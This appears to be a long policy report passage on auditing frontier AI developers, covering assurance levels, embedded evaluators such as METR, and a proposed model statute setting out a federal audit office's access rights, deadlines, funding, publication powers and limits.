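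The UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, had relied on similar pledges since 2023, with uneven results. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept theirs by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models with the institute after their launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart.

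A public institute does not need a fee from the developer, but it may struggle to hire. Haven observed that some leading AI researchers in private companies earned nearly $1 million a year, far more than government agencies typically offer. Public funding also does not guarantee access, since a developer that breaks a voluntary pledge of access faces no legal penalty.

### What an audit's conclusions can support

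An audit based on six days with a selected set of transcripts and one based on 11 weeks with internal data justify different degrees of confidence, even if both lead to a published report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale to show this difference. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. It must draw on "deep, secure access to non-public information." The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend on how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must take on trust.

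| Level | What the auditor examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
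| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company continuously, in enough depth to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it has never let staff use an unreleased model before the model's safety tests were complete. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might compare the test dates with a usage log the company supplied. With more access, the auditor could interview staff, inspect computing records and look for uses that the log omitted. To rule out deception, the auditor would need a way to detect false information in all of these sources, including from employees who knew an audit was coming.

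Brundage and colleagues say that auditors may need, among other things, access to model internals, training processes, information on how computing power is allocated, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. Auditors should also set their own criteria instead of only checking tests the company has chosen. An audit's conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change, since a new model or a change to its software could make the report misleading within weeks.

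On this scale, METR's investigation at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-1, because OpenAI limited the subject and chose much of the evidence. The work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including company-wide data and staff interviews, but it examined only one source of risk. Neither investigation could rule out deliberate deception. The proposal should help readers see that "independent assessments" are not all equivalent. Its contributors have an interest in the demand for audits, since several work for organizations, including METR, that assess AI models or promote auditing.

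### Auditors on the company's staff

A developer can also set up an internal audit unit that reports to the board of directors instead of the managers it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a unit could have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders. The EU's voluntary code of practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories may use insiders or outsiders for the assessment.

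Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's governance. These audits require quite different skills and timing.

| Subject | Examples | How quickly findings go out of date | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Dangerous capabilities; filters that block harmful answers | Quickly | Scarce specialists in AI safety |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logging, incident response | More slowly | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing |
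| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, escalation of concerns | Slowest | Established methods of governance auditing |

A specialist organization such as METR is well suited to testing models, while an experienced consulting firm may be better at checking whether a release committee followed its own rules. Internal auditors have an advantage where the work requires frequent access to live systems. The timing of audits matters most for models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits.

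They also discuss a mixed arrangement in which the company's chief auditor brings in outside specialists and decides who may see the most sensitive files. This reduces the risk of leaks but lets an employee control what evidence the outsiders see. An internal auditor's position is much like an inspector general's, except that no statute prevents management from interfering. Reporting to the board helps, but less when the founders dominate it.

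Internal auditors cannot replace outside ones, but they could make an outside audit easier by keeping dated copies of safety tests and release decisions before anyone knows which will matter.

### The pledges to host evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The pledges left open who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes "a lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators, and evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

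Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is to lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses, a condition Accenture would probably not meet.

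METR came next, with much better access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

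Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the terms Anthropic announced, it cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. These terms improve on those for the assessment published in November, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. McCandlish said that assessment had begun well before the embedded program and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions do not show how the new terms work in practice.

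Anthropic has planned three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier's terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers freedom to publish one of four conditions for evaluating frontier models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. SecureBio's terms fall short of that standard, although Anthropic has said it will consider expanding them.

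Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners who work inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but examiners have a legal right to be in the bank, and the bank does not choose them. Anthropic chose METR, and no statute would prevent it from ending the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for, it said, violating its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information." CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, but these would help only if employees also trusted the company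 not to punish them. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make such interviews less useful. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an employee who does not know what the company permits will probably tell an evaluator less.

### Why developers limit access

Theft is a serious concern. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them may be able to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, because the model can stay on the developer's computers, but training records and code can also help a thief or a competitor. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors.

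Evaluators can become targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organization that holds secrets from several competing developers would be a more valuable target than one that tests public models, so developers can reasonably demand strong security before they share anything.

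Confidentiality is harder to settle, because the most sensitive evidence may also be the most relevant. Anthropic argues that information about computing and training could help competitors or malicious users, so it should go to evaluators, who would publish reasoned conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, doubts that such conclusions are enough. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so they cannot develop safety standards if the public must rely on evaluators' opaque judgment.

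Cotra's argument is strongest where experts could interpret the same evidence differently, as METR said they could with much of what Anthropic redacted. It does not require publishing every file, since some could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and the company's board and, in some cases, regulators the full version. McCandlish's fear of helping competitors is a much stronger reason to withhold evidence from the public than from a regulator bound to secrecy.

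Cost is a large developer's least persuasive reason for refusing access altogether. The $400,000 of credits that METR used at OpenAI is less than 0.1% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for the state laws' main duties. Employees' time may be scarcer than money, especially during an incident, when the people who can answer an auditor's questions are also trying to repair the damage. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied access and computing credits for its work. If every developer needed a thorough audit each year, donations would probably not pay for enough evaluators, and payments from developers would recreate the conflict of interest that METR avoids.

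## The protections a frontier AI audit office would need

Baltimore's inspector general, Isabel Cumming, lost access to city records on January 22, 2026, according to the ruling quoted in CBS News' *Judge rejects Baltimore's emergency request to block inspector general's access to records* (2026). The court ordered the city to restore her access on September 21, 242 days later. Frontier AI models go out of date much faster. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, so a dispute as long as Baltimore's would outlast about five leading models.

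A late audit still has some value, because an older model may have millions of users and its faults may carry over to later models. But it cannot influence the decision to release the model. An AI audit office therefore needs the same protections as other audit offices, but they must work within weeks.

The model statute below creates a US federal office that can examine any frontier AI developer operating in the country. No such office exists, so the evidence for each clause comes from elsewhere. In the table, "tested" means a similar rule has been through a real dispute or an experiment, "analogy" means a similar rule operates in another field, and "reasoning" means there is little evidence beyond the argument.

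| Clause | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models, systems and staff | METR could not run the model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident | Analogy |
| Deadline and fast court review | Baltimore's 242 days | Analogy |
| Own counsel with capacity to sue | Chicago's inspector general never got a judge to read the disputed documents | Tested |
| Pay outside the ordinary scales | Government institutes cannot match developers' salaries | Analogy |
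| Power to buy computing and expertise | METR depended on computing credits from OpenAI | Mostly reasoning |
| Levy on developers | The White House budget office withheld the inspectors general's council's money | Tested, except for automatic payment |
| Protected head | The removals of January 2025 | Notice rule tested and found weak; stronger remedy rests on reasoning |
| Right to publish | Developers redacted much of METR's evidence | Analogy, with examples on both sides |
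| Protection for informants | Former colleagues of dismissed OpenAI staff were reportedly afraid to speak | Analogy |
| Limits on the office | Complaints about inspectors' conduct in Atlanta and Baltimore | Mostly reasoning |

### Access to models, systems and staff

The access clause entitles the office to use any frontier model that a developer is training, using internally or selling, with and without its safety filters. The office's staff get read-only accounts on the systems that hold training logs, test results, incident reports and release decisions, and may interview employees in private. After a serious incident, the developer must keep a working copy of the model until the office has tested it.

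Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer to this than the Illinois law does. Its July 22 draft would give outside auditors timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems," whereas the Illinois law mentions only materials. But the bill does not guarantee auditors their own accounts, so a developer's employees could still run the searches and see what the auditors were looking for. In Baltimore, Judge Pamela White repeatedly said that the inspector general should be able to get records without revealing her targets. After losing direct access, Cumming's office requested the emails of 36 city employees and had received only one employee's emails by the time of the judgment, according to CBS News' *Judge sets deadlines for Baltimore to restore inspector general's access to records*.

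Developers can fairly object that each new account gives thieves another way in, and that nobody could take back a stolen copy of the model weights. The clause therefore keeps the weights on the developer's computers and forbids the office to copy them. Inspectors read the most sensitive records in the developer's secure rooms, and the system logs everything they open. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend security clearances for people who test the internal workings of highly capable models. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of the audit team, or using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share. Summaries written by the developer's own model would be risky, because the auditors would be relying on a product of the company under audit.

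These precautions reduce the risk of theft but cannot eliminate it. If a developer can show that one form of access is unsafe, it may offer another that provides the same evidence. If the office disagrees, a judge decides.

Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors already have comparable access. Anthropic decided to let METR use many of its internal systems, which suggests that an AI developer can also grant such access, although that arrangement is new and Anthropic can end it.

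### A deadline and a judge

The second clause sets a timetable for disputes:

1. The office sends a written demand that identifies the records and gives a reason.
2. Within five days, the developer hands over everything it does not dispute. It must supply the rest or file an objection with a federal judge, and may not alter or delete any of it.
3. The judge reads the disputed records in private and rules within ten days of the objection.
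4. An order to disclose takes effect three days later, which gives an appeals court time to pause it. The developer then pays up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day it disobeys.
5. If the records concern an unreleased model, the developer may not release it until ten days after supplying them, or until the judge upholds its objection. The hold ends 45 days after the demand unless the developer is disobeying a court order.

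The developer can go before a judge before paying any penalty, as the Supreme Court required in *Patel*. The developer might argue that the hold is itself a penalty, so the clause also lets it ask the judge to lift the hold at any time.

The penalty depends on revenue because a fixed sum means little to a large company. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding records from a licensed verifier. For a developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million a day, the maximum fine would be 1% of daily revenue. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses the 5% formula for large online platforms that defy certain orders. Baltimore shows why a penalty should start automatically. *Judge orders Scott administration to restore database access to the Inspector General* (Reutter, 2026) reports that White gave the city two business days to restore access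 and found "a pattern by the city to delay, diffuse and deny." A week later, Cumming had to return to court to ask for a finding of contempt.

US merger law already uses a similar hold. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials demand more documents, the wait generally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them, which gives the companies a reason to answer quickly.

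A developer might object that the hold turns an auditor into a licensing authority, and that a hostile office could time its demands to help a competitor. The clause limits this risk by allowing one hold per model and giving the office no power to reject a release. A developer that supplies everything on the fifth day can release its model on the fifteenth. Even a two-week delay still matters, though, when a developer's lead lasts seven weeks.

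Ten days is also very little time for a judge who has never read a training log. The judge may appoint a technical adviser with a security clearance, but some rulings will be worse because they were made quickly. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal court to move quickly when a developer challenges an order from the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a dangerous model. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days. The government could also enforce the order without proving irreparable harm, the requirement that prevented the dismissed inspectors general from getting their jobs back. The bill does not extend these rules to refusals to hand over records, so the attorney general would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit in those cases.

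### Lawyers who can go to court

The third clause lets the office sue in its own name, through lawyers it employs or hires, to enforce a demand, stop obstruction or defend its right to publish. This clause has some of the best evidence behind it, because Chicago's inspector general lost for lack of a lawyer, while Baltimore's won with her own. Different laws applied in the two cities, so having a lawyer doesn't fully explain the different outcomes, but neither inspector general could have obtained a judgment on access without one.

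Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier that was refused records could only refer the case to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had asked to take part. There is good reason to give an audit office separate lawyers. The government might, for example, be negotiating a defense contract with a developer that the office is suing, and officials who need the developer's cooperation may not want to enforce an auditor's demand. The Justice Department would defend the Act's arrangement by arguing that in such cases the government should have one position in court. The clause leaves safety fines and all other litigation to the Justice Department.

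A frontier AI audit office should not face the standing problem that ended GAO's suit against Vice President Cheney, because a federal agency that asks a court to enforce a lawful demand against a company is doing ordinary law enforcement.

### A refusal before a release

Suppose a developer tells the office that it will release a new model in 30 days. The model refused 98 of the 100 dangerous requests in the developer's safety test. The office wants the training logs to check whether the developer trained the model on those same requests. If it did, the score would be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones. The developer considers the logs a trade secret.

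Under the bare access right, the office is entitled to "necessary" records but has no deadline, no release hold and no power to sue.

| Day | Bare access right | Model statute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The office requests the logs | The office demands the logs |
| 5 | The developer's lawyers are still considering the request | The developer hands over most of the logs and asks a judge to protect the rest |
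| 10 | The developer refuses and offers a two-page summary | The judge is reading the disputed logs in private |
| 15 | The office explains why the summary is not enough | The judge orders disclosure but lets the developer hide its data suppliers' names |
| 18 | The developer refuses again | The office reads the remaining logs in a secure room |
| 25 | The office refers the case to the attorney general | The office finds that 60 of the 100 requests were in the training data |
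| 28 | The attorney general's staff are reviewing the case | The hold ends; the developer is repeating the test with new requests |
| 30 | The developer releases the model | The developer may release the model; the office can publish its finding from day 35, once the developer has had ten days to propose corrections |
| 75 | The attorney general sues | No dispute remains |
| 284 | A court orders disclosure | No dispute remains |

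The last row assumes that the attorney general's suit takes 209 days, as Cumming's did from filing to final order. By then the model would have been public for more than eight months, and at the pace Epoch AI measured, about five other models would have taken the lead. An appeal could add delay.

The real difference could be smaller. A developer that fears bad publicity may settle soon after the attorney general sues, and a judge may miss the ten-day deadline. The example also assumes that the office can understand the logs within a week. A developer could obey the statute on the fifth day by handing over millions of unsorted records, and an office without specialists or computing capacity would learn little from them before the release.

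### Pay, computing and outside experts

The office would need the power to set its own salaries, hire without another agency's approval, and fill any budgeted post during a government hiring freeze. US financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission already pay more than the General Schedule allows, partly because they compete with banks and law firms for staff.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of people for AI auditing. They describe the estimate as rough and scaled to an industry with $25 billion in annual US revenue. Auditing for a single threat, such as AI help with biological weapons, could require up to a dozen auditors. The mix of skills matters as much as the number of people. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, technical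 specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams.

With a higher pay ceiling, taxpayers may resent an inspector who earns more than a cabinet secretary, and the office would still pay less than the nearly $1 million a year that some leading researchers earn. But it doesn't need to hire those researchers for every audit. Many people accept lower pay for work they consider important, and a higher ceiling would make their pay cut smaller.

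Some inspectors will later join the developers they inspected. Those hoping for such a job may avoid offending a future employer, and those who already have an offer could leak inspection plans, as happened with KPMG. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions. Under the model statute, inspectors may not work for a developer within a year of examining it, and people who leave a developer may not examine it for two years. Because experts are scarce and a long ban could discourage good candidates, the ban on joining a developer covers only companies the person examined, and the office pays the person's salary if they have no other job during the wait.

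The office may also sign contracts for computing, software and specialist advice under the government's normal rules on competition. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts and agreeing on terms in advance, so that an office can bring them in quickly. When a test has to run on the developer's computers, the developer must provide enough capacity at cost. Because this would be a legal duty, the developer could not lawfully withdraw its help after a harsh report.

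Buying computing power elsewhere raises another conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest sellers of it, and each either develops frontier models or has invested in a company that does. The office could use government supercomputers for its most sensitive work and split the rest among several suppliers. This suggestion rests mostly on reasoning rather than precedent, because the District of Columbia's inspector general has independent contracting power but does not use it to test AI models.

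### A levy that arrives on time

A hypothetical office has 200 employees. The 140 technical specialists cost an average of $450,000 each, including benefits and overheads, and the other 60 employees cost $200,000 each, so the payroll is $75 million. Computing adds $15 million and secure offices add $10 million, for an annual budget of $100 million. If the developers the office covers have combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% of revenue covers the budget, and a developer with $40 billion in revenue owes $40 million.

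The clause copies the compulsory levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Because the federal budget office withheld money that the inspectors general's council already had in its account, the model statute also requires the Treasury to pay the levy to the audit office on fixed dates without anyone's approval. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* offers some legal support, because it upheld an agency's funding outside the annual budget process. No federal audit office has tested whether automatic payments would continue under a hostile White House. The FRONTIER Act avoids this question because its fees cover only the cost of registering developers.

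Guaranteed funding weakens the legislature's control over a powerful office. Congress would therefore set a maximum budget every five years, and GAO would audit the office's spending. A developer that pays a large share of the levy may also expect better treatment, but it would have much less influence than a client has over a private auditor because it cannot withhold the levy or choose another inspector.

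### The head of the office and a hostile executive

A President may want American developers to grow quickly and consider audits a nuisance. Removing the head of the office would be the simplest way to stop the audits. The head should therefore serve one nonrenewable seven-year term, and a state could also bar removal without cause.

A federal office probably cannot have that protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because it would use legal powers against private companies. Placing the office under Congress would not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an officer it can remove.

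The model statute instead requires 30 days' notice to Congress, with detailed reasons, before the office's head can be removed. A removal without notice has no effect, and a court must immediately restore the head's access for the rest of the notice period. This remedy is untested and would only delay a removal, but the delay would give Congress time to protect the audits under way.

A President can influence the office by appointing a friendly head, without removing anyone. The statute therefore requires the office to audit every large developer's compliance each year and to test the developer's most capable new model. The head can add audits but cannot cancel the required work, and must report any delay to Congress. Legislators will then know which work the office has not done, although these rules will not make a reluctant office thorough.

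The FRONTIER Act gives its officials less protection than this. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department promotes American business, would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers, and the Under Secretary would have no fixed term. The bill also lets state attorneys general who join the scheme sue developers, and the President cannot dismiss them. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case has to wait. A US attorney general who wanted to help a developer could therefore sue and settle for very little. The model statute lets the state's suit continue unless a judge finds that the federal case will fully protect the public.

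The bill would also bar states from imposing new audit or transparency duties on AI developers. A single national rule would spare developers conflicting demands, but it would prevent states from creating offices whose heads could have stronger protection than the Constitution may allow for the head of a federal office.

### The right to publish

The office decides what its reports conclude and when they appear. Before publication, the developer has ten days to request corrections of factual errors and the removal of passages that would expose trade secrets, help someone build a weapon or weaken the security of a model. The office can accept or reject each request. If it refuses to remove a passage, the developer can ask a judge to block that passage. Neither the developer nor the executive can remove the conclusion. The full report goes to the relevant congressional committees, which must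 keep the passages withheld from the public secret.

The FRONTIER Act usefully requires a licensed verifier to send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit the version officials read. Officials may also see the supporting materials on request. For the public version, the developer makes the redactions. If another official considers a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it. The model statute instead lets the office decide first what to redact.

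The office cannot undo a mistaken disclosure. If it revealed how a developer trains its models, competitors could copy the method, and the government might owe the developer compensation under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. A disputed passage therefore stays secret until the judge rules, but the office can publish the rest of the report on time.

Other regulators differ in how much they publish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission releases most of its inspection reports on plant safety, while American bank supervisors keep their examination findings confidential, partly because bad news could start a bank run. AI is closer to nuclear power in that the public bears much of the risk of an accident and cannot inspect the technology. But an AI report may describe a weakness that anyone with an internet connection could exploit, so the office may delay publishing such details until the developer has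 had a reasonable time to fix it.

### Protection for informants

Records show an auditor only what someone wrote down, but an engineer may know that a manager ignored a failed test or told staff not to discuss it in writing.

The model statute protects anyone who gives the office information about safety or obstruction, including contractors, former employees and the staff of outside audit firms. A confidentiality agreement cannot prevent them from talking to the office. US securities rules already prohibit companies from using such agreements to stop people reporting violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a developer dismisses an employee within a year of the employee talking to the office, the developer must prove it had another reason, and a judge can order it to keep paying the employee's salary until the case ends.

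The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it would not protect employees who lose their jobs for doing so.

Developers will worry that an employee could take valuable files and claim to be an informant. The protection therefore covers only information sent through the office's secure channel, not disclosures to the press or a rival. Employees also may not take more than they reasonably need to explain the problem. Some reports will still come from people with a grudge, but the office can check their claims against the developer's records, which it is entitled to see.

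### Limits on the office

An office with these powers could do real damage. CBS News' *Baltimore Mayor Scott defends clash with inspector general* reports that the mayor complained that Inspector General Cumming had sent dozens of requests without clearly defining her investigations, and that the city claimed her office had been "rifling through everyone's documents." CBS News' *Association of Inspectors General celebrates Baltimore judge's ruling to grant IG access* reports that, after the judgment, the mayor said nobody was properly overseeing her use of records. Cumming has denied misusing her access. An AI developer could make the same accusations against an audit office, so the statute should provide a way to find out whether they are true.

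The model statute places these duties and limits on the office:

- It may examine only compliance with AI safety law, catastrophic risks, and the truth of developers' claims about safety.
- It records every search of a developer's systems. A judge can inspect the record, but the developer cannot use it to follow a current investigation.
- It may not read customers' private data or developers' legal advice without a judge's permission. Showing legal advice to the office does not waive the developer's privilege.
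- It may use what it learns only for audits and related enforcement, and may not pass one developer's secrets to another company or to agencies that buy or promote AI.
- Employees may bring a lawyer to an interview.
- An outside panel reviews the quality of its audits every three years and hears complaints about its staff.
- It cannot approve, ban or recall a model.

The last limit is debatable, because an office that finds an urgent danger may want to stop the model immediately. The office should still send its evidence to a regulator that can act, rather than act itself. An auditor who approves a release has a reason not to discover later that the approval was a mistake, and a developer will contest access much harder if any record could lead to a ban. The FRONTIER Act divides the roles similarly, requiring a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce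 within 72 hours. A Secretary who favors the developer may do nothing, so the model statute requires the office to tell congressional committees at the same time.

A developer could use each limit to challenge an audit, and a large company can pay for many challenges. Complaints to the panel therefore do not suspend an audit. A written reason for each demand could reveal an informant or warn someone under investigation, so the office may give the full reason only to the judge and a general one to the developer.

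### Who should do the auditing

The statute could give all the work to public employees, or let the office license private firms, assign them to developers and pay them from the levy. It could also divide the work between public employees and private firms.

| | Public office | Licensed firms, assigned and paid centrally | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines developers | Public employees | Private firms chosen by the office | The office tests the most dangerous capabilities; firms check governance and most security |
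| Main advantage | Its own legal powers and no other clients | Can add specialists quickly | Uses scarce public experts where secrecy matters most |
| Main weakness | A hostile executive can weaken all the work at once | Firms may want consulting work from developers | A problem may fall between the two |
| Protection of secrets | Fewer organizations hold them | More organizations hold them | Firms see fewer of the most sensitive files |
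| Best evidence | Nuclear and aviation inspection | The Gujarat experiment | A comparison of nine audit systems |

Stein and colleagues compared who carries out the checks in nine systems, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, approval of radio devices and audits of company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and checking was costly. Private auditors did more where there were many companies and the tests were standardized. For AI, the researchers recommended that public bodies take part directly in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, could handle governance, most security checks and simpler tests that only involve asking a model questions. The researchers did not measure which arrangement works best.

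Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private auditors than on government, because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and speed to do all the auditing themselves. They also want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. A central body that assigned and paid auditors would largely achieve both aims. The FRONTIER Act would license audit firms but still let each developer hire its own.

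The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. But these checks would be optional, and the verifier would normally be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved willful misconduct. Immunity lets a verifier accept difficult work without fear of ruin, but it also removes a reason to be careful, which makes regular checks more important.

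The few firms that understand frontier models may already advise a developer's competitor, and a developer should be able to reject an auditor with a specific conflict of interest. If only one qualified firm remains, random selection of auditors cannot protect against a lenient one. A firm might also treat a developer gently in the hope of selling it other services. The license should ban those sales during the audit and for two years afterwards, even though some large consulting firms will decline the work as a result.

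Combining a public team with licensed firms is the best choice while there are only a handful of frontier developers. The public team can test a small number of models closely, and the firms can check the larger volume of meetings, access controls and release procedures. The combination also makes both parts harder to weaken. If a President replaced the head of the office, firms with multi-year contracts and automatic payments could finish their audits. The office could detect a firm that had become lenient by repeating some of the firm's work.

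The office should repeat some of each firm's checks, often enough that every firm expects it. It could start with the share used in Gujarat, repeating one-fifth of the checks without warning and basing part of the firm's pay on the results. Nobody knows whether that share would work for AI, where a governance judgment is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement. The office should therefore publish how often its results differ from the firms', so that the legislature can change the share or move more of the work into the office.
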